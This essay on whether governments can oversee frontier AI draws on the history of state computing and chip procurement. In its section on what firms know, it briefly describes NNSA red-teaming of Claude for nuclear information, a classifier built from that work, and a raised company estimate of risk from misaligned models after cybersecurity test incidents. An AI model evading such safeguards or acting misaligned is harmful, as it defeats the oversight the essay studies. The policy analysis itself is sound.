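# Can governments oversee frontier AI when the expertise sits in private firms?

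## What oversight needs to know, and where that knowledge sits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. A few private companies make these models, including OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which makes Claude). The companies employ most of the people who know how to train such models, own or rent the computers that training requires, and see the results of their internal tests before anyone else. But governments answer to the public for the consequences, which could include helping people break into computer networks or build weapons.

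Frontier AI has both civilian and military or security uses, and industry has overtaken the state in such dual-use technologies before. Governments once built the most advanced computers and cryptography, but they lost that lead. The Pentagon, once the chip industry's largest customer, now buys a small share of its output. Officials could still judge what industry made in only some of these cases. The question is whether they will be able to judge frontier AI, and what governments can do to influence that.

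Oversight is the ability to find out what a firm's technology does, judge whether that is acceptable, and enforce that judgement. An overseer needs access to the model itself and often to the records of how the firm trained and tested it. It also needs the skill to interpret what it sees, independence from the firm so that it can reach its own judgement, and the authority to act on the result, for instance by delaying a release or ordering a repair.

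Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. A ministry with a legal right to inspect a model will learn little if nobody there can design a test for it. Skilled testers who see only what the company shows them will miss whatever it leaves out. Testers who hope to work for the company next year may go easy on it. A testing body that lacks only authority can find a dangerous flaw but can't stop the company from selling the model.

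### Building a technology and judging it

Evaluating a frontier model takes different expertise from building one. To build one, a company needs vast numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of data and staff who have done it before. An evaluator asks narrower questions, such as whether the model would help a novice make a nerve agent, or whether its safeguards hold up when an expert tries to get round them. Answering the first question takes a chemist and some time with the model, but the chemist does not need to know how to train one. Governments have often been in this position as expert buyers, able to specify, test and refuse products they cannot make.

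The distinction has limits, because someone who knows how a model was developed also knows where its faults are likely to be. A tester without that knowledge can measure how the model answered the test questions but has to guess how it would answer others. The ability to evaluate therefore comes in degrees, and overseeing frontier AI might require nearly as much of it as the builders have.

That worry leads to a pessimistic argument with three premises:

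1. Private firms build frontier AI.
2. Only those who build it understand it.
3. Those who do not understand a technology cannot oversee it.

If all three are true, governments cannot oversee frontier AI.

Kim (2026), a researcher on technology and international security, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that governments that play no part in building a technology lose influence over it and lose sight of where it is going. In Kim's account of the early internet, the US Defense Department paid for the first network, federal agencies defined the rules for moving data across it, and private firms worked inside that state-designed framework. Kim contrasts this with AI, where companies built their own framework with their own capital.

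Kim also gives a counterexample. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments regulated them without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. They set rules for which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before a product went on sale. This suggests that a government can oversee technology it did not build. It is weaker evidence against the third premise, because a regulator that makes the developer prove safety still needs someone who can tell a good proof from a bad one. The same is true of delegation, in which the firm's own staff or a hired third party carry out checks on the government's behalf, because somebody in government has to know whether the checks were any good. The third premise therefore seems right in a modest form. A government needs enough in-house expertise, meaning technical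 skill among its own employees, to reach a judgement without relying on the supplier's.

The argument then depends mostly on the claim that only builders understand their models, which Kim's essay gives reason to doubt. Kim writes that the companies do not fully understand their models either; they enlarge a model, observe what it can do, and adjust. If builders learn what a model can do largely by testing the finished product, then a well-equipped outsider can run tests too, and the builders' advantage is smaller than it looks. This also implies that nobody may understand the model well enough to vouch for it.

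The claim that only builders understand a technology can be tested against history. If governments have lost the technical lead in some technology and still judged it competently, the claim is false as a general rule, and what those governments did is worth studying. Cases in which officials lost both the lead and the ability to judge show how that happens. Neither kind of case can prove that AI will behave like aircraft or computer chips, but if the general rule is false, anyone who thinks AI is an exception has to explain why.

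### Who builds the frontier

Private firms build frontier AI, and they now own most of the computing power used to train large models. Training one takes an AI supercomputer, a single site packed with chips designed for the purpose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public records to cover about 500 of these machines from 2019 to 2025. It includes a machine if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one when it started work. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership.

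Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, puts the growth of total private capacity at 2.7 times a year and of total public capacity at 1.8 times. For the leading machines alone, Pilz and colleagues found nearly the same rates, 2.7 and 1.9. At those rates, the ratio between the best private machine and the best public one doubles about every two years. In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI from 200,000 chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine then, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance.

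The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. One newly discovered machine could shift the shares, so the 80% private share is approximate. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, which suggests that the missing machines are mostly private and that the true private share is higher. Any computers that intelligence agencies keep secret would lower the private share, but they would have to be very large to lower it much. The shares are also based on who owns the machines, so they don't reflect government use of company chips rented through the cloud.

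Newer estimates are based on chip sales, so they do not depend on anyone announcing a machine. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", which presumably includes most of those owned by governments, so the newer data cannot directly update the public share.

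The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. Together the five had about 6 million, perhaps a third of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at around 20 million some months later. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s, about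 a fortieth of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's computing power had grown seventeenfold in two years.

Computing power is only an ingredient, so a more direct measure is where the people who publish new models work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five in collaboration with companies, and two came from other organisations. The count uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, with criteria that somewhat favour companies. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, mattered historically, had over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train. Companies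 can meet the last two criteria much more easily than universities can. The list also could not include a classified government model. Even after a generous discount for these limitations, the gap is large, and the premise that private firms build the frontier is about as secure as any empirical claim in this field.

### What firms know and what states know

Firms hold much of the knowledge that oversight needs, though not necessarily all of it, including how they train their models. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withheld the size of several of their largest models, the amount of training data and the length of training. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 news article typical of coverage of model launches, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos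 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

 

AI companies recently disclosed more than they do now. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they reveal, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and then fell to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. This secrecy is largely a choice, and a law could reverse it. Pilz and colleagues expect governments to find it increasingly hard to track what AI can do, and suggest requiring companies to report key data about their computing infrastructure. This would give governments access to the data, but it would not help a government that could not interpret the reports.

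Companies also hold the records of what people ask their models and the results of in-house tests. In its 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An official who reads the card can see that the estimate rose, but cannot redo it without the underlying evidence.

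Governments hold knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, lists federal resources that no company can replicate: classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that wants to know whether its model could help a terrorist build a bomb needs government experts, who can recognise a dangerous answer but may not legally explain why it is dangerous.

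Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, shows how a government and an AI firm can combine what they know. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic said in August 2025 that, after a year of such tests, the agency drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about reactors or medicine. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

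Checking the classifier was harder, because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. They used invented conversations for the test instead. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

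Those numbers are less reassuring than they sound. Together they imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful nuclear conversations are surely a tiny fraction of real traffic, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Once the classifier was in use, news from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and it wrongly flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic found the errors by having a second system review flagged conversations together. The government had validated the classifier on invented prompts, but the company held the evidence of how it worked on real ones.

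Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called the project "security theater". Khlaaf argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, it has none to reveal and the classifier is unnecessary. This is a strong objection, although a model might still assemble something dangerous from public sources. Settling the question would require knowing both what went into Claude's training and which facts about weapons are sensitive. Anthropic knows what went into the training and the NNSA knows which facts are sensitive, so neither can settle it alone.

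The arrangement was voluntary, and a political dispute soon put it in doubt. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, an NNSA spokesperson said (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). By June parts of the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, had lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). Access that depends on a contract can end because of a dispute about something else, and in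 this case the government was the one to withdraw.

### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

In the study of regulation, information asymmetry is a situation in which the overseen firm knows things that matter and the overseer does not. The use of AI to speed up AI development is an example. A company can see how much of its research its own models now do, but OpenAI writes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into this and lack reliable ways to measure it. OpenAI thinks this use of AI may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade. The asymmetry first limits officials' access to information, but it can also weaken their skills, since officials who never see the relevant data do not learn how to interpret it.

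Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. An agency that depends on a company for information, recruits and a sense of what is technically possible may come to see the world as the company does.

OpenAI's proposal illustrates the risk of capture but doesn't prove that it has happened. Much of the proposal would strengthen the overseer. It asks Congress to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, more money, competitive salaries and access to classified computers, and eventually to require the most capable models to undergo the centre's tests before release. It also suggests that AI researchers from outside government work there for short periods. They would bring in skill, but the centre would be somewhat less independent if they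 came from the companies whose models it tests and expected to return.

The proposal is much less generous with authority. The centre would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline for finishing its tests, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper, and it would make companies publish the findings and say how they responded. These are respectable arguments that an independent legislature might accept, but they come from a company that the centre would test. Under this plan, that company would still decide whether to release a model, however alarming the test results were.

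## Computing, 1943 to today: laboratories that became expert buyers

The US government paid for the first American electronic computers and was their main user for years. By the mid-1960s it was buying from an industry that could survive without its business. Its nuclear weapons laboratories still remained good at judging computers, which counts against the claim that only the people who build a technology understand it. Other agencies began with similar skills but lost them, so what the laboratories did differently matters.

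### From commissioning computers to buying them

In 1943 the US Army needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them, so it paid for ENIAC, a room-sized machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes that became the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. The Harvard historian Matthew Hersch says in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that without American government support the digital electronic computer "would not exist". That can't be tested, but spending figures support a weaker version of the claim. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in the computer field in the 1950s, and federal contracts covered more than half of IBM's research and development. An Army laboratory could publish a list of every modern electronic computer in the country.

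One way agencies tried to get these machines was through the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, which acted as their expert agent. Its staff chose suppliers, supervised construction and ordered the first three Univacs, which were among the first computers sold commercially. When technical problems delayed the Univacs, the Bureau's engineers built a computer of their own, which went into service in 1950. Being able to do that strengthens a customer's position with a late supplier. But the Bureau's role in computing ended in the mid-1950s, and it lost its expertise, for reasons that had little to do with computers. Political rows over science policy and over its work on battery additives had led to deep cuts in its research budget.

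The Navy's codebreakers, by contrast, kept their team together in a private company. In January 1946, when the wartime staff were about to leave for civilian life, two of their engineers and some business partners founded Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota. The Navy moved its computing laboratory there from Ohio, and the company in effect became the laboratory. The office-machine firm Remington Rand bought the company in 1952.

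Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of today's Energy Department. Los Alamos built its own computer in the late 1940s, but the laboratories soon found that they could get faster machines by telling companies what they wanted. IBM went ahead with its 701 computer in the early 1950s partly because it had assurances that each laboratory would buy one. In 1955 Livermore ordered a machine called LARC from Remington Rand. The competition for the contract required transistors instead of vacuum tubes, a specification that advanced the technology before anyone had built the computer. IBM began Stretch for Los Alamos in 1956, installed it in 1961 and built seven more. Half of the Stretch machines it sold went to nuclear weapons work.

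The laboratories could write these specifications because they knew their own calculations in detail. They also wrote much of the software for the machines, including operating systems, so they quickly found a design's shortcomings. They continued this work after they stopped paying for development. When the Cray-1 supercomputer appeared in the 1970s, the laboratories bought it, although its maker had developed it without the Commission's money.

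By then the technical lead had passed to industry. Airlines and banks wanted computers, IBM's System/360 of 1964 made business the main market, and companies grew large enough to run their own research. They hired some of their research staff from the government. The first director of IBM's main research centre came from the Office of Naval Research, and the head of its applied science department came from the government's Oak Ridge laboratory. The Systems Development Corporation, a non-profit that wrote software for the Air Force's air defence network, chose not to match outside salaries because it saw itself partly as a university for programmers. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. This helped American industry, but a government that wants to keep experts can't run all its institutions this way.

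### Ramo-Wooldridge and the conflict of interest

The weapons laboratories could compete for staff because their scientists were not civil servants. Under an arrangement dating from the Second World War, the government owned the buildings and equipment, while a university or company ran the laboratory under contract and employed the staff. This let the government keep most of the control while avoiding civil service pay scales. It also meant that the government's best judges of computers were formally employed by contractors.

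The missile programme took this idea further. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that it could have an intercontinental missile by 1960, but only if it radically reorganised the project, which then centred on the aircraft maker Convair. The committee wanted an unusually able group of scientists and engineers to control all the technical work. The Air Force had no such group, and its advisers thought no aircraft company had one either. In September 1954 the Air Force gave the job to Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company that could recruit leading scientists.

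Ramo-Wooldridge provided what the Air Force called systems engineering and technical direction. It worked out how the parts of the missile should fit together, reviewed the manufacturers' work, and told them what to change. The Air Force kept control of policy and contracts, and it barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making the missile or any component. Atlas and Thor missiles both flew successfully before the end of 1957. The Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960) reviewed the arrangement and concluded that it had worked "extremely well". The programme also had the highest national priority and all the money it needed, so its success was not due to the management scheme alone.

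The referee, Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, belonged to a company with other interests. The division, by now called Space Technology Laboratories, saw the government's plans and its contractors' trade secrets. In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with its financial backer, Thompson Products, to form TRW. Thompson supplied parts to the aircraft industry, and the ban on making hardware did not cover it. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning the division into a non-profit institution, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995).

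The Air Force's reviewers reached a similar view a few months later. They found that the Air Force had become much better at planning and buying missiles since 1954 but still could not direct their development without outside help. They recommended a permanent civilian contractor that did not compete with industry, to plan ahead, sketch the initial design of new systems, evaluate companies' proposals and monitor their progress. The reviewers included executives from Hughes Aircraft and Bendix, which had something to gain if a rival lost its privileged position. Their case for change was still good, because a company will hesitate to show its secrets to a competitor.

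The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company, was founded on 3 June 1960. It had 15 staff after one month and more than 1,700 after six, three-quarters of them from Space Technology Laboratories, a division of TRW. The Air Force had kept most of its experts but moved them to a new employer. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Simon Ramo, a founder of TRW, told the Los Angeles Times (*Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great*) that he had suggested it, partly to free his firm for other business. The Office of Technology Assessment's historians write that TRW did not want to give the division up. Both accounts may be true, because TRW kept the division and the Air Force had to build a new organisation beside it.

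### How Aerospace judged other companies' work

The new corporation had no contract with the missile makers, so they had no obvious reason to listen to it. The Air Force therefore put what it called enabling clauses into the missile makers' contracts. Under these clauses, according to Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, each company agreed to attend meetings, answer Aerospace's technical questions and accept its technical direction. If a direction meant changing the contract, it went out as a numbered directive in the names of both Aerospace and the Air Force, since only a government official could commit public money. Aerospace could advise and press, but the Air Force made the final decisions.

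Access to trade secrets was the most sensitive issue. Aerospace promised to protect a company's private data as carefully as its own, but warned that it would hand the data to the government if required. Employees in sensitive posts had to disclose their outside interests. Jensen's assurance that everyone was pleased with these policies deserves less weight because Jensen was Aerospace's general counsel. The contract terms are still informative because they gave an outside body access to companies' data and a route to binding decisions, which a testing body that relies on companies' goodwill does not have.

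Aerospace became one of the best-known examples of what is now called a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. FFRDCs are usually non-profit or university-run and work almost wholly for government. In return for privileged access and steady funding, they agree not to make a profit, manufacture products, work for commercial clients or compete for federal contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* reserves the status for long-term needs that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. An agency that sets one up must still have enough expertise of its own to oversee it objectively, according to SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, a plain-English guide to the procurement rules.

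Non-profit status does not make a body independent of its sponsor either. The military's analysis centres had no products to sell, but they still had to please the services that funded them. In 1961 the Army wanted to remove Ellis Johnson, who ran its main analysis centre at Johns Hopkins University. The university refused to dismiss him, so the two sides ended the contract and the Army moved the staff to a new organisation, the Research Analysis Corporation. A senior analyst joked that its initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". In the same year the RAND Corporation, which analysed strategy for the Air Force, failed to support the service's case for the B-70 bomber, and RAND's budget was initially cut in half. The Pentagon restored the money before the budget reached Congress.

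### The Bell Report

President Kennedy asked in July 1961 whether the government was contracting out too much of its research. The Bureau of the Budget answered the following April in its *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the Bureau's director, David Bell. Bell's group included the defence secretary and the head of NASA. Federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and institutions outside the government did over 80% of the work.

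Bell's group thought that relying on contractors was in the national interest and did not want to reverse it, but found that the practice was weakening the government's own laboratories. Contractors offered better pay and facilities and often got the more interesting projects. Government scientists were left with routine tasks and the chore of evaluating the growing number of contractors. Hiring a contractor also let an agency avoid fixing the problems in its own laboratory.

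Pay was the most serious complaint. Many officials in charge of major programmes earned much less than the university and company staff who carried out minor parts of them. For at least ten years the government had failed to attract its share of the best new PhD graduates in mathematics and physics, the top quarter of engineering graduates, experienced weapons engineers and senior laboratory directors.

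Bell's group wrote that full-time officials who answer to the President and Congress must decide what work to do, when, who should do it and at what cost. They also had to be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results, which required enough technical skill inside government that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". The Defense Department in particular had come dangerously close to letting contractors' employees do the job of senior officials. Bell's group also saw that this could happen without anyone intending it, because a series of individually sensible decisions to contract work out could erode the government's ability to manage any of it.

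The group said the government should be a "sophisticated buyer", one that knows what it wants and how to get it. It admitted that officials could not yet tell whether they were getting a good product for their money. Where they lacked technical standards, they tended to check instead whether the contractor had followed administrative and financial procedures. Any overseer risks doing the same, because paperwork is much easier to inspect than a missile or an AI model.

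Most of the proposed remedies were meant to make government laboratories better places to work. The laboratories should get important projects, their directors should control their own money and staff, and their scientists should go back to university for about a year in every ten. The group also suggested a new kind of government institute, with its own board and pay system, that would be public but have the flexibility of a non-profit company.

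Some of this was under way when the report came out. The Defense Department and the Civil Service Commission had planned joint visits to nine defence laboratories that spring to find out which rules were hindering their work. In September 1962 the Defense Science Board (1962), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, unanimously approved a study that agreed with most of Bell's conclusions. Kennedy (1962) pressed Congress for pay reform, and that October it passed a law making comparability with private salaries the principle for federal pay. The next year, the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held six days of hearings on how the Pentagon and NASA had responded.

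Congress capped the Pentagon's total spending on the outside centres. The caps did not keep pace with inflation, so centres had to cut staff or look for other customers. In 1964 and 1965 a House subcommittee investigated Aerospace's salaries, fees, buildings, moving costs and sick leave, but did not try to evaluate the corporation's technical work. Bell's group had described this habit two years earlier.

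The comparability principle did not settle the pay problem either, at least for the scarcest skills. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI infrastructure business, expects AI specialists to keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best people. Higher pay alone would not be enough, which is close to what Bell's group thought in 1962.

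### Buying supercomputers from a consumer market

Buying computers became hardest for the weapons laboratories after the Cold War. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in 1992, and after that the laboratories had to vouch for ageing warheads without setting any off. They needed simulations far more detailed than existing computers could run. But according to Glickman in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, civilians had been buying vastly more chips than the military since the late 1970s, so companies had good reason to design for civilians.

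The Energy Department responded with the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1995. The laboratories would use commercial processors where they could and spend their money on what the market did not supply, chiefly ways of making thousands of processors work on one problem. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories from Pentium Pro chips, which it also sold for ordinary computers. The machine passed a trillion calculations a second in December 1996. The laboratories still specified what the whole machine had to do, though no longer every part of it.

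The laboratories check bidders' claims with benchmark codes, programs that strain a computer in the same ways as the laboratories' real simulations but contain no weapons secrets, so any bidder can have them. A bidder runs the codes on existing hardware and predicts how fast they will run on the machine it proposes to build. The prediction then becomes a target in the contract. Bell's group had complained about "brochuremanship", the elaborate proposals that companies produced when the government had not worked out what it wanted. Benchmarks are a good defence because the bidder has to commit to a number that the laboratory can check.

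Laboratories and companies design the machines partly together. Laboratory scientists explain which operations slow their simulations down, the company's engineers explain what the next chip can do, and each side adjusts. The department also pays for some of the research. In 2017 it awarded six companies $258 million for work towards exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, and required the companies to cover at least 40% of the total cost. When a machine arrives, the laboratory tests its speed and reliability before making the final payments. If it fails, the laboratory can withhold money or reject it.

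Refusing a machine is a weaker threat when a replacement would take years. Argonne National Laboratory was expecting a computer called Aurora from Intel in 2018, but Intel abandoned the chip planned for it. The department kept Intel as the supplier, changed the order to a much faster machine and waited until 2023 for the hardware. Lockwood defends such delays as the result of measured bets on technology that nobody has built before. That is fair, but the department was also lucky, or prudent, not to have relied on Intel alone. Frontier, an Oak Ridge machine with chips from Intel's rival AMD, became the first publicly confirmed exascale computer in 2022. El Capitan, which also uses AMD chips, followed at Livermore in 2024.

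### Does the Energy Department still specify?

The Department of Energy still acts as an expert buyer for its largest scientific machines. In October 2025 it announced Discovery, a successor to Frontier due for delivery in 2028, after a competition in which Oak Ridge published its technical requirements and benchmarks in advance. The department took a different approach to two AI machines it announced the same month: Lux, also at Oak Ridge, with chips that AMD was already selling, and Solstice, at Argonne, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It wanted these machines quickly and expected the companies to contribute capital and share the computing power. Asking suppliers to help pay leaves the department less room to make demands about the design.

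The department has even less influence over AI models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for the weapons laboratories to use. That December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, under a presidential programme to apply AI to science. Laboratory scientists can test these models on their own problems and decline to use them, but the companies trained them mainly for other customers. The department began reviewing its Anthropic contracts in 2026 because of a political dispute over military use, not because a laboratory had found the model inadequate.

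So the department increasingly accepts AI products as companies design them. Its bargaining power has shrunk along with the public share of computing power. It can still evaluate a product it did not specify, but its scientists no longer see the design early, which is how they used to learn about a machine's weaknesses before it arrived.

Lockwood sees the supercomputing programmes as proof that government can rely on contractors without losing its knowledge or its talented people, but the laboratories may have kept their skill only because they had a mission of their own that needed it. A weapons designer with a bad computer soon notices the bad simulations, while a regulator who misjudges a company's product may not find out for years. Bell's group would probably have agreed. It called significant and challenging work the most important element of a successful laboratory, and thought a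 strong one ordinarily needed a major mission and a major source of funds. The Bureau of Standards also fits the pattern. It mainly advised other agencies on their computers, and its expertise did not last once its budget came under political attack.

Aerospace is harder to fit into this account, because its engineers built no missiles and their whole job was to judge other companies' work. The organisation still runs an FFRDC more than sixty years later (The Aerospace Corporation, 2024), which suggests that evaluation can be a lasting mission, though it does not prove competence. Because a rocket either flies or fails, its engineers also learned from each launch whether their advice had been right, an advantage that a regulator who only checks paperwork lacks. The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Evaluators do not have to build the technology, but they need demanding work on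 it and regular evidence of their own mistakes. Officials who only read AI companies' safety reports would have neither that work nor that evidence.

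## Semiconductors, 1958 to today: from largest customer to one percent of the market

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. By 2016 the Pentagon bought just under 1% of the world's semiconductor output. It was buying far more chips than before, but civilian demand had grown much faster. For much of that period, the Pentagon tried to keep some control over a technology its weapons depended on. It lost its influence over chip design decades before it lost its assured supply of the best chips. Its ability to check chips for tampering also declined, for a reason that had little to do with its market share.

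### How military orders created the market

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds all the components of an electronic circuit on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958. The armed services hadn't asked for it, though they had good reason to want it, because their equipment contained thousands of separate parts wired together and any connection could fail. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, says that the Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding a different way of shrinking electronics, and that the integrated circuit fitted none of them. Kilby was assigned to an Army-funded scheme for stacking ceramic wafers into modules. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) says that he thought this a dead end and worked out the integrated circuit while colleagues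 were on holiday.

The government had backed the wrong technologies, but it recognised the right one quickly. With Air Force money, Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. The Air Force also paid for most of the company's first integrated circuit factory in 1961, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. Private customers were more cautious, and IBM decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. The Air Force soon did the same for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. These two decisions brought integrated circuits into large-scale production.

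The government paid high prices for the first chips, which made it worth building a factory, and ordered large volumes, which gave companies the practice they needed to bring costs down. It paid in instalments as work progressed, which reduced manufacturers' risk. It also wanted a second company to be able to make each part, so know-how spread through the industry.

The Pentagon gained knowledge and influence in return. It told manufacturers in detail how their products performed, which required testing them and tracking failures. Its requirements also changed the technology. Early transistors used germanium, which worked only over a narrow range of temperatures. Military demand for something hardier was a major reason manufacturers switched to silicon.

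### Which market each figure measures

Published figures for the military share vary widely, mostly because they measure different markets. Slomovic gives three sets, covering integrated circuits, all semiconductor devices, and sales by companies that make chips for others. The third set leaves out chips that companies made for their own use. IBM's production for itself was nearly 15% of the American total.

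Two later studies compare the Pentagon's chip purchases with the world market. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) gives a rough estimate. For *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (2016), Radack, Cohen and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that works for the Pentagon, also interviewed chip manufacturers about how the government could become a customer they wanted.

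| Year | Government share | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | US shipments of integrated circuits, all federal agencies | Slomovic |
| 1966 | 53% | Same | Slomovic |
| 1968 | 37% | Same | Slomovic |
| 1960 | 48% | US shipments of all semiconductor devices, all federal agencies | Slomovic |
| 1977 | 12% | Same | Slomovic |
| 1979 | 10% | US sales by companies that make chips for others, military and aerospace use | Slomovic |
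| 2004 | 1–2% | World semiconductor sales, Pentagon-related demand | Defense Science Board |
| 2016 | Just under 1% | World semiconductor output, Pentagon systems and programmes | Radack and colleagues |

Radack and colleagues also write that the Pentagon made up over half the market in the mid-1960s. But they cite the same page of a 1971 book that Slomovic used for integrated circuits, and the figures there include NASA and other civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's own share was somewhat lower. None of this changes the direction of the trend or how early it began. Between 1962 and 1968, the government's purchases of integrated circuits rose from $4 million to $115 million a year, while its share of the market fell by almost two-thirds.

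The 2004 figure is rough because the Pentagon did not know how many chips it used. It buys weapons, and the engineers who design a weapon's subsystems choose the chips inside. The Defense Science Board found that even the main contractors knew little about where those chips came from. But the nuclear weapons laboratories specified and tested the computers they bought. A customer that never deals with the product directly will struggle to stay an expert buyer, however much it spends.

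### Why the Pentagon could not buy its way back

Radack and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge chip factory at $10 billion to $14 billion in 2016. Running it and developing its manufacturing processes could add several billion more, and its technology would be out of date after about five years. Spread over those five years, a $10 billion factory costs $2 billion a year, excluding operation and process development. The Institute had earlier estimated that the Pentagon needed $300 million to $400 million worth of custom chips a year, a figure the Defense Science Board cited in 2005 but thought was probably too high. The factory's annual cost is at least five times that figure, though the two estimates are more than a decade apart.

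The Pentagon could presumably have paid for the factory, but it would have struggled to keep it busy. Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that move through a factory in batches of 25. One batch can yield about 100,000 chips measuring 4 millimetres by 4 millimetres, more than most weapons programmes need. A typical leading-edge factory processes at least 30,000 wafers a month, enough for about 120 million chips of that size.

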